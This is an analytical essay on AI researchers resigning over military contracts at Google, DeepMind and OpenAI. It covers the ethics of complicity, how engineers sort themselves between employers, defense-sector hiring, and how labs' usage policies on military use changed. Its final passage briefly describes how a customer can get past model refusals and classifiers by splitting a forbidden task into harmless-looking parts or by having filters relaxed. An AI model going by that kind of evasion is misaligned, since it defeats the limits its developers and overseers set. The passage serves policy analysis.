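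Unlike a civilian engineer who refuses military work, a conscript who refuses to serve commits a crime, so many countries exempt conscientious objectors, often in return for civilian service. The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, and if the draft resumed, its law would exempt only people who oppose all war. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court declined to exempt men who objected only to the war in Vietnam. A civilian engineer can resign over a single war, customer or contract clause without having to convince anyone that the objection is sincere. But this freedom also makes it harder for a well-paid engineer to say, as a conscript can, that there was no choice.

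### Who resigned, and why

Laura Nolan left Google in 2018 over Project Maven. She told The Guardian in 2019 that she had not worked on the video recognition herself but had realized she was still part of the kill chain. In 2026 she told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that people who build general-purpose technology had not necessarily expected to work for a defense contractor and suddenly found themselves working for one.

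The senior employee who resigned from OpenAI was Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work. She did not object to military work in itself, and wrote that AI "has an important role in national security" (quoted in Landymore's *Open Season*). But she thought surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorization, deserved more deliberation than OpenAI had given them. She also said the company had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails. She left on good terms, expressing "deep respect" for Altman and the team, according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*. She might have stayed if OpenAI had negotiated more slowly and set firmer limits.

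Alex Turner left DeepMind on June 9, 2026. He described his attempt to stop Google's Pentagon deal in two essays, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) and the longer *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The longer essay begins in January, when federal immigration officers shot two people dead and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the officers' department. He tried to end those sales, then turned to the Pentagon negotiations. He spent vacation days writing 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, which would have prohibited autonomous targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defense. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never told Turner what they thought of it.

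The word "lawful" in the Pentagon's terms did not reassure Turner, because the department had claimed that it was legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela, most of whom he believed were probably fishermen. After Google signed, he could not work. He left without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Another reason he left was that he had begun to think he could do better AI safety work elsewhere, but he believes he would have stayed a few more months without the deal.

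René Mayrhofer, who resigned in June, wrote in his farewell letter that he was a pacifist, according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He acknowledged his privileged position and did not blame colleagues who stayed. He had joined Google in 2017 as director of Android platform security and later moved to a principal engineering role, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. He also objected to Google's retreat from its environmental commitments. His job was to secure phones, so he was refusing to work for the company rather than to build a particular system.

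Two more DeepMind staff, Liguori and the researcher Andreas Kirsch, resigned in October. Both had objected publicly in the spring, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and began to question her role as she learned about Project Nimbus. She told Biddle that she could not go on working for a company that was going to help kill people, and wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer expected its technology to do society more good than harm. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified uses, and that the company seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. He also doubted that Google's governance was good enough to develop superintelligence safely.

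A company could therefore keep some objectors by negotiating better contract terms. Kalinowski and Turner both accepted some military uses, and Kirsch's stated complaint was about control, but no contract terms would have satisfied Mayrhofer.

### How many have left

In 2026, five people publicly blamed military work for their departures, one from OpenAI and four from Google, including three from DeepMind. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had also left by early August. Turner had urged Dean to threaten to quit over the deal and was glad he left, but notes that no public information links his departure to the deal, so the count excludes him.

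Five is a minimum. According to EconoTimes, the BBC spoke to several people who had left DeepMind or were leaving over its military contracts, but gave no total. One anonymous employee told the BBC that "a lot of people" who felt strongly about DeepMind's change of position had left. But when Turner published his longer essay in the summer, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, Mayrhofer. Others may have left without telling him, and a lifelong ban on criticizing Google would give them good reason to keep quiet.

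Known resignations are about as common, relative to the number of protesters, as they were in 2018. About a dozen people quit over Maven, according to Fortune (2018), and 4,000 had signed the letter against it, a ratio of 0.3 percent. For the 2026 letter, the ratio is 0.4 percent, with four known resignations and roughly 1,000 signers. Some who quit may never have signed, and one resignation more or less would change the second figure by a quarter. Still, there is no sign that protesters have become much less willing to leave.

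These numbers are very small compared with the 31 percent of AI researchers who said in the 2019 survey that they would resign, or threaten to, if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. That share of the roughly 1,000 DeepMind staff eligible to vote on the union would be about 310 people. Only three people are known to have left DeepMind over military work, and one of them, Turner, was based in California. Even ten times as many departures would be less than a tenth of 310.

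But the researchers may still have meant their answers, because the survey asked about something else. Google licensed a general model, under contract wording that it "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, though experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Even so, someone who would quit rather than design a killer robot could stay at a company that sells the military a chatbot without contradicting themselves. One DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone.

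The 31 percent also includes threats to resign, which are rarely public. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because Turner would have expected a threat to produce at least some binding terms, but nobody outside the company can check this.

Resignations also take time. Liguori left almost six months after stopping work, and other objectors may still be looking for jobs. No survey appears to have asked AI staff whether they would resign over a general license to the military, so there is no prediction to compare with the departures so far.

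### Complicity at a distance

Laura Nolan felt responsible for strikes that she would neither order nor carry out. People commonly judge complicity by how much someone contributed to the harm, whether they intended it, and whether they could have foreseen it. A scientist who makes Gemini slightly better at reasoning contributes very little to any one air strike and does not intend it. But the scientist can less easily deny that such strikes were foreseeable, at least since April 2026, when Google's staff learned that the Pentagon could use the model for any lawful purpose.

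Google's supporters might answer that its scientists cannot know what happens on a classified network. Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility." That seems right when the company agreed not to see how its work is used. But by that principle alone, laptop makers would also be responsible, since they cannot see how armies use their products either. The case against AI staff needs a more specific basis, such as the fact that a model can help choose the target, or that Google could have refused to sign without binding limits.

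Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue in *The implicated scientist* that AI researchers are "implicated subjects", the scholar Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system without having created or controlled it. Their reasons are that militaries have funded the field since its early days, weapons makers now use its results, and researchers gain salaries, grants and status from this. They treat being implicated as a reason to look for what one can change, rather than to assign blame. They suggest turning down military funding where possible, discussing the problem at universities and conferences, and joining unions or protests. They expect more from tenured professors than from students, and note that foreign students may face greater risks than local ones.

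The idea makes sense of Mayrhofer's decision, since he benefited from Google's success even though he worked on phones. It helps much less in deciding who should resign, because nearly everyone who pays taxes or has a pension invested in Alphabet is implicated in this sense.

The definition also creates a difficulty because it counts inaction as well as action. If a researcher refuses to improve an air defense system and more civilians die as a result, the same reasoning implicates the researcher in those deaths. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia focus on the harm that weapons do and don't weigh it against the harm that weapons might prevent. They believe that killing a human being is always a profound and unrepairable harm. Someone who is not a pacifist can agree and still think that killing an attacker is sometimes the lesser harm.

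They also suggest that researchers who cannot avoid military funding look for ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective direct action, which goes well beyond refusal. An employer can replace someone who openly refuses, but hidden sabotage could endanger people who rely on the system.

### "Someone else will do the work"

A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many motivated colleagues might leave but that "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers could take their places. If so, a resignation changes little. Its direct effect on the work is roughly

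c × (1 − r)

where c is what the engineer would have contributed and r is the share of it that a replacement would provide. If the replacement is 95 percent as good, the employer loses 5 percent of one engineer's contribution, plus whatever the delay in hiring costs.

For a few people, r is much lower. Turner planned his whole campaign around this difference. He thought Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but that losing Dean could wreck the Gemini project. He also preferred to rely on one person because a company can break up a group by offering a few senior members $15 million each to stay. If some accept, the others can no longer count on everyone leaving together.

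Most engineers are probably right to think that the work will go on without them, but it doesn't follow that they may as well do it. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic about the research will take the job. A simple count of consequences favors accepting it. Williams thought that this count leaves out George's integrity, because it treats his deepest convictions as just one more preference to weigh. The argument that someone else would do the work anyway would also excuse a torturer whose colleague was willing to replace him.

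Replaceability does limit what someone who resigns can claim to have achieved. Someone who quits to avoid taking part succeeds by leaving, whoever gets the job next, but someone who quits to prevent air strikes can succeed only if r is low. In George's case r is greater than 1, so his refusal would speed up the research he opposes.

### Staying to do good from inside

An objector may do more good by staying if their replacement would be worse. Hassabis gave a version of this argument when he told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" so that he could help decide safety questions. He had earlier tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

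Turner answers that Hassabis was already an insider when Google negotiated with the Pentagon, yet the contract contained no binding concession to staff with ethical concerns. He asks when insiders would ever win a binding term if they could not win one on so clear an issue. The question is a good one, but a bad contract does not show how hard insiders pushed or what Google would have signed without them. Turner grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and that the Pentagon would have rejected Turner's own proposal. In that case, he wanted Google to walk away.

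Insiders had some smaller successes. Turner persuaded Dean to sign the court brief supporting Anthropic, and was responsible for eight of the 18 DeepMind signatures on it. The New York Times reported that the brief added to some officials' fears that Google might back out of a military contract again. The signers could hardly have had that effect if they had already left the company. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which Turner takes as evidence that its reviews sometimes work.

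The argument for staying is easy to abuse because it never expires. There will always be another contract to influence, and an insider's salary, shares and friendships all favor waiting for it. Meanwhile, someone who works on the model keeps making it more useful to the military. (This last point applies much less to Mayrhofer, who recognized that he could still do good at Google and left anyway.)

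One safeguard is to decide in advance what would justify resigning. Dean, Hassabis and other senior staff came close to this in 2018, when they pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the making or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the 2026 deal broke that pledge, since the Pentagon wants such weapons and Google gave up its power to restrict how the military uses Gemini. A signer could reply that supplying a general model does not amount to supporting a weapon. Turner asks signers to make that case publicly, admit that they no longer hold to the pledge, or quit. His demand is fair even if he misreads the pledge, because other people cannot rely on it if only the signers know what it rules out.

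### When conscience favors military work

Conscience can also lead people into military work. An engineer who believes that a country under attack has a right to defend itself, and who knows how to stop incoming missiles, may feel as obliged to help as Mayrhofer felt to leave. Such a person can fairly ask the pacifist what should happen to the people the missiles are aimed at, since refusing keeps the objector out of the killing but does not make anyone safer.

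This duty is most convincing when the engineer knows what the system will do and whom it will protect, as a Ukrainian who writes software to intercept drones does. A scientist who improves a general model for any lawful use has no such knowledge, and the next use might be indefensible. The duty therefore supports particular projects much better than it supports open-ended licenses.

The duty is also weaker for foreigners such as Liguori, an Italian living in London. Italy's reliance on American protection through NATO, which defenders of the deal could cite, hardly obliges her to help build whatever the Pentagon asks for. The argument also does not apply to Israel, which is not a NATO member.

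An employer can respect the consciences of both objectors and willing colleagues when the work divides into separate projects. Objectors can stay off the missile software while others write it, much as a hospital can excuse some doctors from performing abortions. This arrangement doesn't work for a general-purpose model. If two scientists who improve the same model disagree about whether the military should get it, one of them has to accept the company's decision or leave.

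## Recruitment and who ends up doing military work

If some of a company's staff resign over a military contract and the company keeps it, the people who apply to replace them will mostly be those who don't mind the work. The objectors look for employers whose work they find more acceptable. If enough people choose employers this way, defense companies can hire the engineers they need without anyone changing their mind about military work.

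### How sorting works

Suppose two companies each have 500 engineers, 120 of whom object to military work. That is 24 percent, the share of CSET's respondents who felt negative about Pentagon projects. The first company then signs a military contract. Over the next few years, 100 of its objectors move to the second company, and 100 engineers who don't object move the other way.

| | Objectors before | Objectors after |
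|---|---|---|
| Company with the military contract | 120 of 500 (24%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Company without one | 120 of 500 (24%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |
| Both together | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |

A survey of all 1,000 engineers would show no change, but a petition at the company with the contract could now attract only 20 objectors instead of 120.

Military suppliers run short of staff only if they need more engineers than are willing to work for them. Refusals can cause a shortage when a skill is rare. For example, if only ten people know how to train a certain kind of model and eight of them refuse, a project that needs four of them is two short.

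Sorting can also give objectors more influence. In the example, they end up making up 44 percent of the second company's engineers. If that company later builds a model that the military badly wants, its managers will face almost twice as many objectors as before the sorting. The effect of sorting on the military therefore depends on which company has the best technology.

### Do AI staff really sort themselves?

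There is little direct evidence on whether AI researchers' views of military work affect where they choose to work. Some of CSET's respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected their choice, but only 72 people answered that question. Other results from Aiken and colleagues are consistent with such an effect. More than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted American technology companies in general. Most also said that their colleagues tended to agree with one another about the implications of their work. These answers could mean that people chose employers for their values, or that they grew to like their employers after joining.

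People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts were also more positive about such work, perhaps because people who already favored it chose those employers, or because working there changed their views. If objectors had gathered in particular places or kinds of company, views might have differed between the East and West Coasts or between large and small employers, but the survey found no significant difference in either comparison. It had so few respondents that it could have missed a moderate difference, so it does not show how strongly people's views affected where they worked in 2020.

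People can also choose employers based only on what they know about them. Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021 believing it was "one of the lesser evil big tech companies," as he told In These Times, and learned about its work for the Israeli military afterwards.

Job histories show a divide between defense and the rest of the technology industry, but they don't show why it exists. Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan (2023), in *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent*, used LinkedIn profiles to track American technical workers, such as software developers and data scientists, between 1998 and 2021. In most sectors, arrivals and departures roughly balanced, but at the Pentagon more than 75 percent of moves were departures. The Pentagon and its contractors also exchanged relatively few workers with other sectors, and their staff stayed in their jobs longer.

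About 20 percent of the Pentagon's technical workers had degrees from universities with top-ranked computer science departments, compared with over 60 percent at the largest technology companies. Gehlhaus and colleagues call this an imperfect measure of quality. The figures on departures may also be skewed, because service members have little need for a LinkedIn profile until they start looking for a civilian job.

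Differences in workplace culture might deter people who have no moral objection to military work. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022), a RAND report, compared the language of official documents from the Pentagon and from software companies. The two were furthest apart on sense of duty and also far apart on hierarchy. They were closest on "clan" culture, which values teamwork and loyalty to the group. However, official documents show the values that leaders want to instill, and an engineer at Google may feel a strong sense of duty even if the company's documents don't mention it.

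### Defense companies as employers

Newer defense companies offer a way into military work that avoids much of the Pentagon's bureaucracy. The protest against Project Maven partly inspired one of them, the German company Helsing. According to Contrary Research, co-founder Torsten Reil could not understand why Google's staff objected to the contract, and he wondered who would do such work "if the best Google engineers are not prepared to work on this." He and two partners founded Helsing in 2021 to build AI for the armed forces of democracies.

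Helsing openly appeals to belief when it recruits, asking for people "who share our conviction that liberal democratic values are worth protecting" in a company description reproduced in Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Helsing?* Revelio estimates from online data that Helsing had about 700 staff in 2024 and 1,060 in 2025. The company also advertises to engineering students in Formula Student Germany's *Helsing*, where it describes its products as "actively deployed." It raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion in July 2026, according to GTAI's *German Defense Start-Up Sets New VC Record* (2026).

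Anduril, which makes military drones and surveillance towers, has grown faster. It had over 3,500 employees in September 2024, according to Mathews (2024). Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told investors that the company had "nearly doubled" its workforce, in a letter quoted in Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026). Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anduril Industries have?* puts the number at 10,820 in June 2026. That may be too high, since doubling 3,500 gives only 7,000, but Anduril had probably grown past 3,500 before the doubling began.

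Palantir had 4,429 full-time employees at the end of 2025. Its headcount grew by 13 percent that year (Lichtenberg 2026, *High-flier*), even though Alex Karp had said in August that he wanted to cut it to about 3,600.

These companies are clearly not struggling to find staff in general, but their growth is weaker evidence about AI researchers. Some of Anduril's new employees build hardware, including more than 300 at its Ohio factory (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026). Many of Palantir's engineers may not do military work, since commercial customers account for $6.8 billion of the $11.2 billion the company expects from its existing contracts.

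The three companies are also small, together employing between 12,000 and 17,000 people, less than a tenth of Alphabet's workforce. They could fill every job with enthusiasts even if most engineers in the industry disliked military work, so their growth is compatible with almost any level of opposition in the surveys.

### Pay, clearance and citizenship

If objectors made it hard for defense companies to hire, those companies should have to pay more than civilian employers for the same job, a premium economists call a compensating differential. Anduril's job advertisements show no obvious sign of one. On the jobs site of a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril, the company offers $166,000 to $220,000 for a software engineer in Seattle and $190,000 to $252,000 for a senior one in Colorado. Several years ago, Belfield gave higher figures of $300,000 to $500,000 for AI specialists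 with little experience, but those may have included shares, which the advertised salaries leave out.

Shares can be worth a lot. In October 2026, Anduril let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $90 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). That is about $120,000 per current employee if Revelio's headcount is right, although early employees probably hold most of the shares. Engineers who want to get rich no longer have to avoid defense. A proper test of the compensating differential would compare total pay for the same job at defense and civilian companies.

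In its annual report for 2025, Palantir told investors that many companies competing for the same staff have greater resources. It also warned that criticism from activists could make hiring harder, but that giving in to them could damage its relationships with governments. Companies list even unlikely risks in these reports, so the warning does not show that activists have cost Palantir any recruits. In the same report, Palantir said that employee disputes had never caused a work stoppage.

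Security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, is a more definite obstacle because the United States gives it only to citizens, with rare exceptions. Export rules also require employers to get a license before sharing technical data about weapons with most foreigners who are not permanent residents. Palantir warns that slow or failed clearances can delay its government work.

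The citizenship rule may exclude almost as many people from classified work as moral objections do. Of the CSET respondents who reported their citizenship, 19 percent were not American, while 24 percent of respondents felt negative about Pentagon projects. If the two are unrelated, about 62 percent of these AI professionals are citizens who feel positive or neutral (0.81 × 0.76). The Pentagon could make more people eligible without changing anyone's opinion, by clearing more foreigners or by moving work off classified networks. Neither would be easy, because the restrictions exist to keep out spies.

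### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025, the US Army created a reserve unit for technology executives, Detachment 201, and made four of them lieutenant colonels. According to the US Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. They serve part-time as advisers and keep their civilian jobs. The Army hoped they would inspire other technology professionals to serve in the same way.

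Three more executives joined the U.S. Army's Executive Innovation Corps in June 2026, including Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory. Piantino said that people with relevant experience "have a duty to offer their service," according to the Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). By then the Army had cut the time it takes to commission such specialists from more than 18 months to about six. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* reports that the Navy plans a similar program.

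The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, credits the first four with helping to place software developers in combat units and to adapt self-driving technology for military robots, but he gave few details. Their civilian jobs limit what they can do in uniform. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesperson says that they must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, and that the law bars them from choosing suppliers. Miller said that Sankar, one of the Army's best-known AI recruits, cannot work on any AI program as a reservist but has helped the Army manage its skilled staff.

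Those rules partly address the concerns about conflicts of interest that defense analysts and others raised with Military.com when the scheme began, but an officer could still learn informally what the Army will want to buy.

Seven part-time advisers add almost nothing to the military's technical workforce. The scheme matters more for its effect on the advisers' own employees. An engineer at Meta who favors military work now knows that a senior executive agrees, and one who opposes it has a new reason to look for another job. Both reactions would lead more engineers to work at companies that share their views on military work, though nobody has shown that either is common.

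### Do limits on military use help a lab to hire?

Anthropic limits how the military may use its models, and it is unusually good at attracting and keeping researchers. These two facts alone don't show that the limits are the reason, though the company's admirers may think so.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 of these researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

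A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's, because it hires so many people. Zeki puts average yearly growth since 2022 at 152 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, the departures equaled about 7 percent of Anthropic's staff at the start of the year and 21 percent of OpenAI's. So growth explains some of the gap, but Anthropic also seems to have lost people at about a third of OpenAI's rate.

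Military policy is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic has drawn engineers from its rivals, because it was already doing so in mid-2025, well before its public dispute with the Pentagon. Engineers were then eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, according to figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, only slightly more than DeepMind's 78 percent. Anthropic also supplied the Pentagon, so a researcher who opposed all military work had little reason to choose it.

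People leaving DeepMind did not consistently choose labs with stricter limits on military work. In the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, but 21 percent went to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan that reasons for leaving included cash offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Zeki's researchers also pointed to DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing.

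Defense companies hired at most the remaining 40 percent of leavers, and probably far fewer, because that group also includes those who went to start-ups, universities and everywhere else. Zeki's published figures do not show how many defense companies hired.

Limits on military use may still matter to some people. Caitlin Kalinowski and Alex Turner both left their employers partly because they thought the limits were too weak. To find out how common this is, a researcher could compare moves between OpenAI and Anthropic in the months before and after February 2026, when OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic did not. Rising share prices would complicate the comparison because they have given Anthropic's staff a good financial reason to stay.

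### Who still has bargaining power

In 2018, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven could expect to find another good job quickly. That is less certain now. According to SignalFire (2026), hiring at 12 large American technology companies is 25 percent below its 2019 level. Hiring of engineers is down by only 11 percent, but entry-level hiring has fallen by about 65 percent. Experienced candidates also outnumber openings by more than at any time in the past decade.

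These numbers show a weaker job market, but its causes and its effect on engineers' power are more a matter of opinion. In These Times, a magazine sympathetic to labor, calls the technology workforce "increasingly precarious." SignalFire, which invests in technology companies and helps them recruit, argues instead that AI tools make engineers more valuable, and notes that layoffs have hit designers and marketers harder. But its figures show only that engineers have done less badly than their colleagues. The low rate at which engineers leave large companies, about 9 percent, could mean that their employers are keen to keep them or that they are afraid to quit.

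AI now writes much of the code at the leading labs, which should in theory make ordinary engineers easier to replace and help military suppliers manage with fewer willing people. But even Palantir, an enthusiastic defense supplier, still needs to recruit. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, wanted to increase revenue while cutting staff. In 2025, its American revenue grew much faster than its workforce, but it still hired nearly 500 more people than it lost.

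New graduates have probably lost the most bargaining power. SignalFire says that companies have automated many of the routine tasks that once trained new graduates, and that graduates of top computer science programs are 45 percent less likely to get an engineering job at a large technology company than a few years ago. A graduate whose only offer is from a defense company is in a poor position to hold out for a civilian job. This may already have pushed some reluctant people into military work, but SignalFire did not measure that.

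A small number of top researchers are in the opposite position. In June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Jeff Dean then left to found a start-up with three other prominent colleagues. Money does not reliably keep such people from leaving. Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

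These researchers are known to be scarce, but there is little documented evidence that they are willing to use that leverage against military contracts. Most of the famous departures of 2026 had other stated or reported causes. A researcher whom three labs want to hire is in a position to refuse military work, but can also get almost anything else from an employer, including computing power, colleagues and freedom to publish. A change in military policy is only one of the things that researcher might demand.

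## Company rules and contracts on military use

If a sought-after researcher persuades an employer to limit military work, the employer still has to write the limit into a policy or contract and keep to it. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all published such limits, and since 2024 all four have removed them or made exceptions. Staff pressure clearly helped produce Google's 2018 pledge, but there is little evidence that it influenced later changes, apart from OpenAI's revision of its Pentagon contract in March 2026.

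### Google's pledge and its removal

Google published its AI Principles on June 7, 2018, six days after telling staff that it would not renew Project Maven. The company listed four kinds of AI that it would not "design or deploy":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
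- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose aim conflicts with generally recognized international law or human rights

Google added that it would go on working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Kelleher (2018) noted in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that Google's pledge followed months of argument inside the company over Maven. This timing is good evidence that staff influenced the pledge. Peter Asaro, an academic who had helped write a letter against Google's military work, called the promise on weapons "really strong." He was less happy with the promise on surveillance, asking "Who and what dictates the norm?" in an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*.

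The pledge had another gap, which mattered little until companies began selling general-purpose models. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, so Google could have argued that licensing it to the Pentagon was consistent with the 2018 wording. Opponents could have replied that installing Gemini in a targeting system is an "implementation" that facilitates injury. If the DeepMind organizers got the old pledge back, it would clearly bar Google from building weapons, but whether it also barred supplying a model that helps aim them would be open to dispute.

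On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its AI principles. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the new page with screenshots of the old one and found that the whole list of prohibited applications was gone. Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, but the new page did not mention weapons or surveillance. Employees can no longer check a project against a list, and nearly everything is left to management's judgment.

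Google wrote in *Responsible AI* that billions of people now used AI, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. These reasons explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge better than why it dropped its surveillance pledge, because a company can support a democracy's national security without taking part in surveillance that violates international norms.

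Google's staff do not seem to have influenced the change to its AI principles. *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (Langley, 2025) reported that several employees expressed dismay on an internal message board, but only after the announcement. A year later, Google (2026) said that the updated principles still guided its work.

Google's internal reviews still stop some projects. In February 2026, the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Two months later, it signed the deal for classified work. According to its 2025 text, Google considers whether a customer needs custom research or widely available technology. The two decisions fit that distinction, because the drone project would have been custom work and Gemini already existed.

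### OpenAI's move from a ban to a permit

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

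OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer, more readable policy. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, then said the company also wanted to pursue some national security uses, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA. The second reason is more convincing, because a clearer policy could easily have kept the words "military and warfare". Nothing in the public record suggests that staff asked for the change or had a chance to oppose it.

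Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone might still allow other support for military operations. For example, an army could use a model to plan supply routes or summarize intelligence without "developing" or "using" a weapon in the narrow sense.

By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval." The current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, apply the same condition to law enforcement. They also ban developing, buying or using weapons, but let OpenAI exempt particular partners from some of the rules. The company has gone from refusing all military customers to deciding which ones to accept. The update did not change the Pentagon deal, since OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) keeps permissions in existing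 agreements in force.

National security customers must also meet principles that OpenAI published in July 2026, and the company claims that employees had a say in them. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) mentions listening sessions across the company and help from research, safety and policy staff and an outside expert, David Kris. The sessions show that management wanted to hear from staff, or to appear to, but the company doesn't say what employees asked for or whether it changed anything as a result.

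In its principles, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without "appropriate human judgment," or attempts to evade legal oversight. It explains that humans can exercise appropriate judgment by deciding in advance what type of target a system may attack, where and for how long, without deciding on each action. The principles could therefore permit a weapon that chooses its own targets within those limits, which most people would consider a lethal autonomous weapon. They also allow AI to help with targeting, subject to "heightened scrutiny."

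### Exceptions at Meta and Anthropic

Meta's Llama models are free to download, but their terms prohibit military, warfare and espionage uses, Mobile World Live reported. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for American agencies and contractors working on defense and national security. A few days earlier, news reports had described how researchers linked to China's army adapted an older Llama model for military use.

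Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* quotes his argument that the democratic world would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones, and that Meta owed part of its success to American values. Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. There is no public sign that employees influenced the decision.

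Meta's exception to its military ban may have mattered most to law-abiding contractors. Gizmodo pointed out that people who have a copy of Llama can do more or less what they like with it. Meta cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer, so the ban had never stopped the Chinese army from using Llama.

Anthropic kept its general rules but began to write exceptions into government contracts. In June 2024, it said selected agencies could use its Claude models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including work against human trafficking and covert influence campaigns. It said it was adapting its terms to governments' needs and legal powers. Its other restrictions, such as those on weapons, still applied.

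The clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is now broader and lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, which tracks the wording of such policies, warns that the public can't know which exceptions Anthropic has granted. An engineer who joins the company because of its published ban on weapons work therefore can't be sure that the ban applies to the Pentagon. There is no evidence that staff asked for these exceptions either.

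### Four steps from a rule to a limit

A company that does not want its model to choose whom to attack can prohibit this in its usage policy and contract, build software that blocks such requests, and monitor what the customer does. A failure at any of these steps can make the rule ineffective.

The policy text is the easiest to change, because the company can rewrite it without asking anyone. It also may not apply to the most important customer, because a signed contract normally takes priority over general terms, and both OpenAI and Anthropic expressly allow exceptions.

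A contract clause binds both sides only as far as its wording goes. If a clause bans "autonomous weapons" without defining them, the parties can dispute what it covers, and a clause that bans only unlawful uses adds little to existing law. The company also needs a way to enforce the terms. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke them, but it would first have to discover the violation, and withdrawing a model in the middle of a war would be a drastic step.

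Technical safeguards can work without anyone going to court. Companies train models to refuse some requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. But software often cannot identify the purpose of a request. "List the vehicles in this picture" could come from a rescue team or from someone planning an air strike. A customer can also divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, or ask the supplier to relax the filters.

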